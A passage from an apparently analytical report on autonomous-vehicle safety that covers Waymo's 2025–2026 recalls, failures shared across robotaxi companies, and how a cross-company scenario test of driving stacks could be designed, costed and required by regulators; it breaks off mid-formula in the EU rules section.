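In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The agency will also try to determine what caused those later incidents. Waymo says it has improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March, according to Bot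 Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential.

A majority of incidents could come after a successful repair if the period after it was longer than the period before, so that majority does not show that the update failed. Suppose NHTSA had counted 100 incidents, 40 in the two months before the repair and 60 afterwards. If the 60 were spread over the following year, incidents fell from 20 a month to five. If they all happened in the first four months, the rate fell only to 15 a month. A growing fleet and school holidays would also change these figures. The public record supports the claim that the failure mode persisted after the update, but it is not enough to estimate how much the update helped.

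Even the number of incidents in one city is uncertain. For Austin, Education Week reports 23 and Claims Journal reports 19, while Bot Mutiny found eight citations, a narrower category than incidents, listed in NHTSA's summary. The figure of 19 comes from correspondence the district sent to federal regulators, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). It may be an earlier count.

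In a worse case in March 2023, a Tesla Model Y using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit a student who had just got off a school bus in North Carolina. Autopilot requires a human driver to watch the road and intervene, and NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the student. The Tesla and the Waymo cars all failed to wait for a school bus, but the Waymo system had to do all the driving, with no driver present to correct its mistake.

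### Closed lanes

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in two ways during the spring of 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19, in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes these entries to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

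Twelve of these 13 entries date from two days. Such clusters are to be expected in a fleet that runs a single stack, because cars that reach the same road works within a few hours are likely to make the same mistake. The 13 entries therefore amount to far fewer than 13 independent tests of the stack. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many cars passed the same cones correctly.

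Waymo suspended or restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. It then updated the software to help the cars recognise construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority and slow down in them. All its driverless cars had the update by June 29. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing repeated entries into construction zones where people were working. The company then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

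Waymo filed a second freeway recall on November 19, covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy, and that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. As with the school buses, the failure recurred after an update. The original cause may have returned, or the cars may have met kinds of closures that the June update did not address. Waymo mentions only "unusual circumstances", which fits either explanation.

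Other companies' cars have also driven into road works. In August 2023, a Cruise car got stuck in wet concrete in San Francisco. In 2025, a robotaxi from Baidu's Apollo Go service fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board. Whether Waymo, Cruise and Baidu share a failure mode depends on the definition. All three companies' cars have entered closed work areas, but the Cruise and Baidu incidents don't count if the failure is defined as passing between cones into a closed freeway lane at speed. A car stuck in concrete might have failed to detect the barriers, or it might have detected them but treated the route as passable. Waymo's explanation is consistent with either error, and the two need different fixes.

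### Police and emergency scenes

Waymo filed its other November recall, which covers the same 4,488 vehicles, because its cars might not obey a police officer directing traffic. According to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a car with software older than the September 17, 2026 release could stop for an officer's signal but not stay stopped. Claims Journal mentions one collision, in which the car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished installing the update on November 6, before it filed the recall.

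Here too, the car stopped correctly and then moved too early. The category "did not stay stopped when required" would cover both the hand-signal collision and the school-bus failures, but their known causes have little in common. In the school-bus failures, the software determined that the car was in the way. In the hand-signal collision, the software may have lost the officer's instruction once it could no longer detect the officer. If so, the opposite happened in the stop-sign tests described earlier, where the tracker's memory kept the car braking after the detector had lost the sign.

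One of the freeway incidents also involved the police. A Waymo car tried to overtake officers who were driving slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic, a manoeuvre known as a rolling roadblock. Rivers writes that the car briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked that too. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, connects this incident with the California ban. An officer's hand signal and a row of slow police cars both require a driver to set aside the usual traffic rules, but software that can interpret hand signals may not recognise a roadblock.

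The best-known record of failures at emergency scenes concerns Tesla. In August 2021, NHTSA began to investigate Autopilot after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes, many of which had flashing lights, flares or cones. The investigation led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023. The remedy gave drivers more warnings to pay attention, while the remedy in Waymo's hand-signal recall changed how the car itself behaves. Both companies' cars have had trouble with emergency scenes, but the recall records list different causes, so comparing those causes may make the companies' software look less alike than it is.

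### The same kind of mistake at three companies

A crash involving a Cruise car is a closer match to the case of the towed pickup. In March 2023, the car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco after losing sight of the bus's front half. Cruise said its software had relied on its prediction of how the front half would move, even though the rear half was in view and slowing down. Cruise recalled 300 vehicles.

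Waymo's and Cruise's software both mispredicted something made of two connected parts, which is a fairly specific failure for two separately developed systems to share. This supports the idea that such objects are hard to predict, in the way that Eckhardt and Lee's model describes. But the companies gave different causes. Waymo's software misjudged the motion of a pickup that faced the wrong way, while Cruise's relied on the hidden part of the bus. A fix that made Cruise's software give more weight to the visible half of a bus would probably not have helped Waymo's, because Waymo's cars could see the pickup.

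If the category is broadened to crashes caused by software wrongly predicting another vehicle's movement, it includes Zoox as well as the other two companies. In April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas predicted that a car approaching the road from a driveway would keep moving forward. The car stopped instead, and the robotaxi could not avoid hitting it. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles. But the broader category would also include a large share of human drivers' crashes, so an engineer at a fourth company would learn little from it about what to check.

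These cases were chosen because they resemble each other. They show that two companies can have similar failures, but not how common such overlap is. To estimate that, someone would have to list all of one company's failures and count how many also occurred at the others.

### Why the counts are hard to compare

The table lists Waymo's recalls since December 2025 for the four kinds of failure. The size of a recall does not measure how often the failure happens.

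| Failure | Recall filed | Vehicles | Events reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations |
| Entering floodwater | May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | July 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents |
| Not staying stopped for an officer | November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision |

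The number of vehicles in each recall mostly reflects the size of the fleet, so later recalls are larger because the fleet grew, even when a single event prompted them. A company with the same fault in 300 cars would file a recall a tenth of the size. The last column also mixes citations, incidents and a collision, and the cars may have made the same mistakes on other occasions that nobody recorded.

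Failures are more likely to be noticed in some places than in others. Austin's school buses have exterior cameras that film vehicles passing illegally, and the district reports violations to the police. In a city without such cameras, the same car could illegally pass just as many buses and receive no citations. Reporting requirements also differ, particularly between driverless cars and driver-assistance systems. A company that monitors its fleet closely may find more failures, and look worse, than one that doesn't.

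Fleets also differ in how often they meet a given situation, so a small operator's clean record is weak evidence that its stack lacks a fault found in another. Waymo's 12 school-bus citations fell within about seven weeks. At two million miles a week, that is 12 in about 14 million miles, or 0.86 per million. If a second company's cars had exactly the same fault, met buses just as often and faced the same cameras, but had driven only one million miles, the company would have a 42 per cent chance (e^−0.86) of receiving no citations, assuming they arrive at random. It would need about 3.5 million miles without a citation to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was lower than Waymo's.

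Miles are only a rough measure of exposure to school buses. A service that runs mainly at night could drive ten million miles and rarely meet one. The rate of this failure should be calculated per encounter with a stopped bus, and the rate of closed-lane failures per closure the fleet has driven past. A company can get these counts from its own recordings, but outsiders can't infer them from the number of citations.

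A study that compares companies also has to adjust for where they operate. Suppose company A has two incidents per million miles on city streets and six on freeways, and drives the same number of miles on each, so its overall rate is four. Company B drives only on city streets and has a rate of three. B looks safer overall, although A does better on city streets, the only roads they share. The usual correction is to weight both companies' rates by the same mix of roads, but B has no freeway rate. Waymo has likewise had no new freeway rate since November 2026, when it withdrew from freeways and its number of new closed-lane incidents there necessarily fell to zero.

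Crash studies would miss many of these failures, even if they adjusted well for exposure. Waymo says that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. That claim can be true even if the cars regularly pass school buses, because the 12 citations and the 11 closed-lane incidents of the autumn involved no collisions. Two companies with equal crash rates could also have entirely different weaknesses. Comparing crash types would reveal more than comparing totals, but only for mistakes that cause crashes often enough to count.

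## What should a cross-model test contain, and how many stacks does it need?

A cross-model test runs a set of stacks, called a panel, on the same scenarios. Testers can do this in simulation, but they can't recreate exactly the same conditions for different companies' cars on the road. None of the studies described so far contains every part of such a test, although most of the parts already exist.

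### The claim and the panel

Before running the test, the tester writes down whether it is meant to show that other stacks crash in the same scenarios, that they have the same kind of failure, or that their failures have the same cause. A tester who decides after seeing the results can usually find a meaning of "shared" that fits them. The tester also writes down the categories of failure and the smallest rise in failures that would count, such as ten percentage points.

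The panel should include at least two stacks from each of several architecture families. With only one stack per family, a tester who finds a failure in just one stack can't determine whether it is specific to that stack or common to its family.

The test should also vary training data independently of design. If every model of one design was trained on data from Boston and Singapore and every model of another on data from Pittsburgh, a failure confined to the first group could come from the design or the data. Training both designs on both datasets produces four models that can separate these explanations. A failure in only the two models trained on Pittsburgh data points to the data, while a failure in only the two models of one design points to the design. UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive can't provide this comparison because all four were trained on nuScenes.

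### Searching, replaying and re-aiming

The tester then searches for failures in each stack, using the same program, starting scenes and number of simulated runs. Every stack needs its own search because most of the failures found in one stack can also occur in a second, while few of the second's occur in the first. Unequal effort would distort the comparison, as the weak search against the imitation-learning system did in *AdvSim*. Some stacks are harder to make fail even with equal effort, so the tester should also report how much each search raised the failure rate of the stack it targeted.

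Every scenario then runs unchanged on every stack, including the source stack. Each scenario runs several times because, as Lambertenghi and colleagues note, identical simulated runs can end differently. A reference driver identifies the crashes that nobody could have avoided, and a second simulator helps to identify crashes that depend on the first simulator.

Replaying scenarios unchanged tests only whether the same scenarios make other stacks fail. To test for a shared failure mode, the tester lets the search adjust each scenario slightly for the new stack without changing its type, so a cut-in remains a cut-in. In the earlier example, a cut-in at 12.9 metres made stack A crash, but stack B crashed only below nine metres. The search will find B's crash if it can change the gap by up to five metres, but not if the limit is three. The tester therefore has to set these limits before the test.

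Re-aiming also gives the target more chances to fail. A stack that crashes at random in 5 per cent of runs has a 64 per cent chance of crashing at least once in 20 attempts. To correct for this, the tester reruns the adjusted scenario and allows the same number of attempts on the controls.

### Controls and an unseen family

Running each stack on the unmodified scenes gives its baseline failure rate. A second control moves the same vehicle at random, about as far as the search moved it. Suppose a stack fails in 5 per cent of unmodified scenes, 12 per cent of randomly altered ones and 30 per cent of scenarios built against another stack. Random movement would account for seven points of the 25-point rise, and the search for the other 18. A disturbance can also make a scene safer, as one of the *AdvSim* results suggests.

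The tester holds out one family until the scenarios, categories and thresholds are final. Before then, the tester will drop scenarios that malfunction, tune the search and settle borderline cases, and any of these decisions can favour failures that the panel happens to share. Because the held-out family had no influence on those decisions, the tester can use it to check for this bias, but only once. If the tester changes the scenarios after seeing that family's results, the family becomes part of the panel that shaped them.

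The tester then publishes the results for every pair of source and target stacks, scenario by scenario, including pairs for which nothing carried over. Six stacks make 30 such pairs. Even if no failure carried over, testing each pair at the 5 per cent level would flag one or two by chance, and a paper that showed only those would be misleading. The full results also let other researchers calculate transfer ratios and error consistency.

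### Local, family-wide and general failures

Suppose the panel consists of A1 and A2, B1 and B2, and the unseen family C1 and C2. The tester replays cut-ins found on A1. The table shows three invented outcomes, measured as the rise in failure rate over the random control, in percentage points.

| Failure | A1 (rerun) | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 40 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
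| Family-wide | 40 | 31 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| General | 40 | 31 | 24 | 28 | 22 | 26 |

The local result is convincing only if scenarios built against the other five stacks do make those stacks fail. Otherwise, the search may be too weak to find their failures. The number of scenarios also matters. With 200, a rise from 5 to 7 per cent is uncertain by about five points either way, which rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

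In the family-wide result, the failures carry over only to A2. A single related stack is weak evidence about the rest of a family, so the tester should also check whether B1's failures carry over mainly to B2, and C1's to C2. Even then, six stacks are too few, because they can be divided into three pairs in only 15 ways. If family made no difference, the true division would still show the strongest transfer within pairs one time in 15, or 6.7 per cent, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold. Eight stacks can be divided into four pairs in 105 ways, so the same result would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, well below the threshold.

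A failure counts as general only if its rate rises clearly in every family, including the unseen one. If B and C fail only on the re-aimed cut-ins, the stacks share a failure mode but not the failing scenarios. If the rate rises in A and B but not in C, the tester should report a failure shared by two families. None of these results establishes a shared cause; that would take a repair that works in more than one stack.

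### How many stacks are enough?

Suppose that a share p of all stacks would fail in a certain way. If the tester draws k stacks at random, all of them fail with probability p^k. The 95 per cent lower bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent, which is

0.05^(1/k).

| Stacks drawn, all of which fail | Lower bound on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
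| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 29 | 0.90 |

Geng and colleagues drew their general conclusion from two models. Even if they had picked the two at random, their result would be compatible with more than three quarters of all models passing. Showing that most stacks fail takes five tested stacks that all fail, and showing that at least nine in ten fail takes 29. If one of ten tested stacks passes, the lower bound on the share of all stacks that fail drops from 0.74 to 0.61. A single stack that passes repeatedly is enough to refute the claim that every stack fails.

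The source stack does not count towards k, because the search chose the scenario for making that stack fail. A panel of six stacks therefore leaves five targets for each source, which is just enough to support a claim about most stacks.

The formula also assumes that the tester chose the failure before seeing how the targets did. Suppose that half of all stacks fail in each of 200 scenarios, and that their failures are unrelated. All five targets will fail in about six of the 200 by chance. Those six would look like universal failures, even though half of all stacks would pass each one.

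Related models count for less than unrelated ones. If n models belong to families of m members each, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. Here ρ measures how much more alike two members of a family are than two models from different families. It is one if relatives always have the same result and zero if they are no more alike than strangers. Twelve models in three families of four, with ρ at 0.8, are worth 12 / 3.4, or about 3.5. If all 12 fail, the lower bound is then about 0.43, whereas it would be 0.78 for 12 unrelated models. The same number of models in six families of two would be worth 6.7, with a bound of 0.64. Once a family has two members, adding a new family therefore helps more than adding a third relative. Statisticians derived this correction for averages, so it gives only a rough guide to the bound. The tester also has to estimate ρ from the panel,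 which is another reason to include relatives.

The panels of stacks used in practice are not random samples. Closed software, simulator requirements and the habit of reusing models from earlier papers favour academic models trained on a few well-known datasets, and exclude most of the stacks that carry passengers. There is also no agreed population to sample from. Researchers could count each company's stack once or weight it by the miles it drives, and a supplier whose software runs in several brands would matter far more under the second method.

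The bounds therefore show what a panel could establish under ideal conditions. In practice, they apply at most to stacks similar to those in the panel. Extending the result to other stacks requires a separate argument, for instance that the scenario is hard because a parked truck hides the pedestrian from any driver, regardless of how that driver learned to drive.

### What the test would cost

With six stacks, 200 scenarios per source and five repeats, the replays take 6 × 200 × 6 × 5, or 36,000 runs. If every search starts from the same 200 scenes, each of the two controls adds 6,000 runs, bringing the total to 48,000. This total excludes the runs needed for the searches and the re-aiming.

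For models that drive from camera images, this takes a lot of computation. Seyam and colleagues needed 1.4 GPU hours per scene. At that rate, 48,000 runs would take 67,200 GPU hours, or four weeks on 100 GPUs. Planners that use the positions of other road users instead of images don't need rendering.

The number of replays grows with the square of the number of stacks, because each new stack is both a source and a target. Twelve stacks would need 144,000 runs with the same settings. Cutting the scenarios per source to 50 would reduce that to 36,000, the same as six stacks with 200. A failure rate of 30 per cent would then be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way instead of six, but the panel could contain six families of two stacks each, rather than three such families. Having more stacks is better for supporting a claim about stacks in general, whereas someone comparing two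 particular stacks should choose more scenarios.

The tester can also run fewer repeats. The 36,000 runs cover 7,200 combinations of scenario and stack. The tester could run each combination twice and add three more runs only where the two results disagree. If they disagree in a tenth of cases, the total falls to 16,560. But a stack that crashes half the time in a scenario will give two matching results half the time, so some intermittent failures will look stable.

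### What existing benchmarks provide

Public benchmarks already let researchers run many models on the same scenarios. According to *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 uses routes of about 10 kilometres with more than 20 kinds of hazard. A stack that gets stuck in the third kilometre never reaches the later hazards, so two stacks' scores on the same route may reflect different hazards.

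Bench2Drive reduces this problem by using 220 short routes of about 150 metres each (*Judge, Then Drive*, 2026). Its 44 scenarios are grouped into five skills, such as merging and emergency braking (*BLUE*, 2026). Each scenario has five routes on average, which may be enough to compare skills but is very few for judging a particular hazard.

Papers that use these benchmarks usually report averages. *Judge, Then Drive*, for example, reports a driving score, a success rate, and measures of efficiency and comfort. Two models that each succeed on 70 per cent of Bench2Drive's routes fail on 66 each. They may share all 66 failures or none, and would share about 20 if their failures were independent. Publishing a pass or fail for each route would show how many they share, without further simulation.

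NAVSIM, another benchmark, checks planned paths against recorded traffic that does not react. It therefore takes little enough compute to run on a large panel of stacks, but its scores are closer to open-loop results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) studies how NAVSIM scores correlate with results on Bench2Drive.

Another problem with the prominent CARLA benchmarks, according to *Fail2Drive* (2026), is that researchers typically train and test their models on the same scenarios. Two models may then agree because both have trained on the hazard, and the benchmark can't show how they would handle an unfamiliar one. *Fail2Drive* pairs each familiar route with an unfamiliar one, with 100 of each according to *BLUE*. The familiar route serves the same purpose as the unmodified scene in the protocol. *Fail2Drive* doesn't target its routes at individual models, so it can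 reveal shared weaknesses but not how specific each model's worst failures are to that model.

Some studies of hostile traffic also use parts of the protocol. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) chose 25 scenes by criteria they had fixed before testing either planner, such as the presence of a car in the next lane. They ran the scenes with and without a hostile car that cut in and braked. Without the hostile car, Diffusion Planner scored 80.5 and a variant the team had developed scored 84.7. With it, the scores fell to 67.3 and 54.0, so the variant was better in ordinary traffic but worse under attack. At-fault collisions rose from 4 per cent for both planners to 23 and 26 per cent, but the gap between those two higher rates is less than one scene.

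When a car cut in or braked ahead of them, both planners braked but never tried to steer around it. This may be a shared failure mode, but the planners have similar designs and were trained on the same dataset, nuPlan. Testing a third planner from another family would have shown whether the behaviour extends beyond these two. The hostile car also reacted to each planner, so the two did not face identical manoeuvres.

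### Scenarios chosen because they defeat the panel

A benchmark can also make failures look shared by keeping only the scenarios in which several systems fail. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) used four methods to generate 3,140 dangerous scenarios in CARLA, ran them on four driving agents, and kept the 2,352 in which at least two agents collided. It then tested the same four agents on those 2,352 scenarios, which it described as having "high transferability".

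Keeping only the scenarios that every stack fails can make unrelated stacks seem to share weaknesses. Suppose four stacks each fail in half of 3,200 scenarios, independently of one another. All four will fail together in about 200. If the tester keeps only those, the four stacks have a failure rate of 100 per cent and seem to share every weakness. A fifth unrelated stack that also fails in half of all scenarios would still fail in only about half of the 200. If it failed in 80 per cent of them, that would be evidence of shared difficulty, because its results played no part in the selection.

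*SafeBench* kept scenarios in which two of the four agents failed, which is a milder version of the same problem. The table shows how this selection affected the surrogate's collision rate. All figures are percentages.

| Generation method | Scenarios kept | Collisions before selection | Collisions after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-collide | 60.1 | 48.9 | 78.9 |
| *AdvSim* | 73.1 | 62.0 | 78.7 |
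| Carla Scenario Generator | 85.5 | 67.0 | 77.3 |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 82.1 | 73.4 | 81.1 |

The methods' rates differed by almost 25 points before selection and by less than four afterwards, so the filter largely explains why the rates are high and similar.

Xu, Ding and colleagues use the share of scenarios kept to measure how well a method's scenarios transfer, and rank Carla Scenario Generator first. But agents that crash often will sometimes crash in the same scenario by chance. On the selected scenarios, the four agents collided in an average of about 75 per cent of runs. At most one agent collided in each discarded scenario, so the average collision rate before selection must have been roughly 56 to 62 per cent. If agents with those rates failed independently, at least two would collide in about 77 to 85 per cent of scenarios. The benchmark kept 75 per cent, so the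 share kept is no evidence that failures carried over between agents. Shared failures would lower that share, because they concentrate the collisions in fewer scenarios. If the agents always failed together, it would be about 60 per cent.

The agents were also very similar. All four learned to drive by trial and error, and the versions used for the selection received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, the car's speed, its rate of turn and a signal for a vehicle in front. They apparently could not detect a car approaching from the side until it was in front. Some shared crashes at junctions may therefore have happened because the agents lacked information that a stack with cameras would have. The team lists the narrow range of agents as a limitation and names Apollo and openpilot as systems to test in future.

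Filtering is reasonable if the aim is a compact set of hard scenarios. To measure generality as well, a tester could use some stacks to select the scenarios and report results only for the other stacks.

### Testing a car the tester cannot see inside

A related problem arises when a tester has a car with unknown software and can afford few runs. Shuo Feng, a researcher at Tsinghua University, and various colleagues build the scenarios on surrogates and correct them as the car's results arrive. The starting point is *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019), which ranks each scenario x by

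P(S | x) × P(x),

the probability that the surrogate fails in it, multiplied by how often it occurs in traffic. The test uses high-ranking scenarios more often than they occur on the road and adjusts the count afterwards. If it uses a scenario 100 times as often as traffic would, each crash there counts as a hundredth of a crash.

This becomes inefficient if the car and the surrogate fail in different scenarios. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, therefore estimate the difference between them,

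f(x) = P(A | x) − P(S | x),

where P(A | x) is the probability that the car fails. About half of the first 50 tests come from outside the surrogate's list of dangerous scenarios, in case the car fails where the surrogate does not. A statistical model then chooses another 50 tests, one at a time, where it expects to learn most about f. With the corrected list, 21 more tests were enough to estimate the accident rate to within 20 per cent. The total was 121 tests, compared with 2,090 for the uncorrected list and about 190,000 for ordinary traffic. The "car" was a simple simulated model, though, and the cut-ins varied only in gap and relative speed.

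For a cross-model test, f is more useful than the accident rate. It is close to zero where the surrogate's result carries over to the car, positive where the car fails more often, and negative where the surrogate fails more often. Calculating f for each pair in a panel would show which failures carry over, while a transfer ratio gives only an average.

A badly chosen surrogate can make the estimated crash rate wrong. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested a simulated car in overtaking scenarios designed around a surrogate more cautious than the car. The estimate did not converge to the true crash rate, probably because the tests missed dangers that the surrogate avoided. When they combined normal, aggressive and cautious surrogates, the estimate converged for all three cars tested. Adjusting the weight of each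 surrogate to suit the car then cut the number of tests needed by a further 22 to 38 per cent. A panel likewise needs varied stacks, because searches against similar ones may all miss the same dangers.

Corrected scenarios differ from car to car, so two cars tested this way have not faced the same traffic. Li, He and colleagues (2024) keep the scenarios fixed in *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning*. Their program chooses 5, 10 or 20 cut-ins, and a weight for each, to minimise the largest error across four surrogates. With ten cut-ins, the estimated crash rates of three other simulated cars were wrong by 20 to 31 per cent on average, compared with 97 to 116 per cent for evenly spread cut-ins. The method guarantees a maximum error only if the new car behaves like a mixture of the surrogates. All seven vehicles in this experiment used the same car-following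 formula with different settings, so the errors for an unrelated planner could be much larger.

In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that failure predictions can become much less accurate even when applied to another version of the same program. They studied two computer games and a simulated walking robot, not cars. For a game in which three agents have to reach landmarks without colliding, they trained networks to predict which situations would end in failure. They scored the predictions by average precision, which is 1 if a network ranks every failure above every success. A network trained on the tested agents' own failures scored 0.67, while networks trained on other versions scored 0.12 and 0.31.

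Combining the three networks and adjusting their weights over 10,000 tests gave a score of 0.54. But one of the three came from the tested agents, so the program mostly had to identify which network to rely on. Someone testing an unknown car wouldn't have a network like that at the start.

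## Who could run such a test on closed commercial systems?

Comparing commercial systems requires every company to let an outsider run its software or cars through the same scenarios as its competitors'. No government appears to require this. Approval authorities in the European Union come closest to having the power to do so, because they are allowed to test a vehicle before it goes on sale, but they assess each vehicle separately.

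Companies have good reasons to refuse. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the cars sold in the United States, gave several when it commented on draft UN rules. The documents behind a safety argument reveal years of design work, and each outside reviewer might leak them. In American lawsuits, the other side can demand internal records, so a company's own analysis of its faults may become evidence against it. Outside review also costs money and delays releases. These comments concern documents, but they apply at least as strongly to a list of crashes. A company that joins a panel also risks being ranked last.

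### Access to the software or the car

A company could keep its stack on its own computers and connect it to an outsider's simulator. At each step, the simulator sends sensor data and waits for the stack to return steering and braking commands. The outsider can search for failures in every company's stack with equal effort, without seeing any code. Most of the work is in modelling each company's cameras, lidar and vehicle. If the model of one company's lidar is poor, its stack will seem worse than it is.

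Even this kind of access reveals a lot to both sides. Suppose a driving system crashes whenever another vehicle cuts in with a gap below some threshold between zero and 20 metres. A tester who halves the range after each run can find that threshold to within 10 centimetres in eight runs, and rivals would like to know it too. The company receives every scenario on its own computers and can save it for training.

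Track tests don't need a simulator, and testers can buy any car on sale. Euro NCAP, a consumer programme, already runs the same tests on cars from many makers, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) accepts Euro NCAP's pedestrian and cyclist scenarios as guidance. But operators don't sell their robotaxis, which also may not drive outside the areas their maps cover. Track time is also limited. At 15 minutes a run, the 36,000 replays in the six-stack example would take 9,000 hours, or more than four years of 40-hour weeks. With 20 scenarios per source instead of 200, they would take about five months. Testers would still need to get the scenarios from a search done elsewhere, and an update could change a car before the tests ended.

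A regulator could instead send every company the same scenarios and ask for the results. This would cost the regulator little, and the companies wouldn't have to hand over their software. But each company would use its own simulator, so nobody could tell whether a better result came from a better stack or an easier simulator. Running one open stack, such as Autoware, in every company's simulator would give a rough idea of how much the simulators differ. A company could also repeat a scenario until its stack passed. An inspector could make that harder by fixing the software version in advance, watching the runs and repeating a few on a track.

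The simplest arrangement is for companies to send each other the scenarios in which their systems failed. The receiver learns nothing about the sender's code and can test in private. But the sender chooses what to send, and would probably leave out failures that it hasn't fixed or that might matter in a lawsuit. The receiver also doesn't have to report the results. The exchange could therefore make cars safer without showing how far any failure applies to other systems.

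### Writing a scenario down

Companies can already exchange scenarios in a common format. ASAM, a standards body for automotive development and testing, publishes OpenSCENARIO, which describes what road users do and when. A companion format, OpenDRIVE, describes the road. OpenSCENARIO has an XML version, which suits a single exact scenario, and a programming language, which can also describe a range of scenarios, such as any cut-in at a gap of 5 to 15 metres.

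Whoever writes the file has to choose what triggers each manoeuvre. If the other car pulls in four seconds after the start, a slower stack meets it at a larger gap, as in the earlier example. If the car pulls in once it is 12 metres ahead, both stacks face the same gap, but at different closing speeds. The file also leaves out much of what the simulator supplies, such as tyre grip and how the images look.

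Several organisations run scenario databases, including Safety Pool at the University of Warwick and StreetWise at the Dutch research institute TNO. Their scenarios come largely from recorded traffic, accident data and expert analysis. These scenarios are useful for testing one car, but a cross-model test also requires a record of which stack and version failed, how many runs it did and how many it failed, and how the same stack performed in the unaltered scene.

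Any published scenario can end up in a company's training data. The driving software may then pass a published test, such as a cut-in at 12 metres, without having become better at handling cut-ins in general. Keeping some scenarios secret helps only once, since a company that records its test runs will have them afterwards. A better safeguard is to fix the software version, generate new variants of each scenario, and publish them only after the tests have been run. The EU rules already require an identification number for the approved software, which would show whether the cars on the road run the version that passed.

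### What the law requires

None of the rules below appears to require anyone to test whether a failure found in one company's vehicles also occurs in another's. The last column shows how such a failure could still enter the process.

| Rules | What the authority examines | Scenarios common to all companies | Possible way in for another company's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | One system and its maker's evidence | No fixed list | The assessor asks for evidence on a missing scenario |
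| European Union | One vehicle type | A minimum list, where relevant | The authority adds a test |
| Britain | One vehicle or type | None in the Act | Lessons from an incident investigation |
| United States | Defects, after sale | None | Questions to several companies |
| China (awaiting approval in June 2026) | Level 3 and Level 4 systems | Standardised scenarios | A new scenario in the standard |

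A UN forum adopted two related texts on June 24, 2026. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries that write such rules into their own law, including the United States and China, and UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's approvals. This is probably why Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. According to a United Nations notice dated July 30 (2026), Regulation 185 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months. That period was still running in early December 2026.

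Both texts require a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They also require monitoring of the cars on the road and audits of the manufacturer's safety management. They rely on these more than on strict test methods and pass marks, as Japan's representative explained in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). An authority may run its own tests to confirm the manufacturer's evidence. But under proposed guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the test scenarios depend on the system's features, where it is meant to drive and what its safety case covers. If a test goes badly, the manufacturer repeats it and, if the result holds, develops a remedy, in a procedure that involves only the assessor and that manufacturer, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance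 and interpretation document* (2026).

In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering society SAE proposes letting assessors point out scenarios missing from a manufacturer's evidence and ask for more. An assessor who had seen one company's car drive past a ramp closure sign could then ask the next company about closed ramps. To protect trade secrets, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asks in its comments that nothing an assessor learns from a competitor's system influence an assessment. Taken literally, this would rule out such questions. A narrower rule could protect the competitor's name, code and explanations but let the assessor reuse the traffic situation.

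The EU rules are more specific. They cover driverless vehicles on set routes or in set areas, as well as automated parking. In a cut-in with closing speed v, a vehicle with seated and belted passengers has to avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

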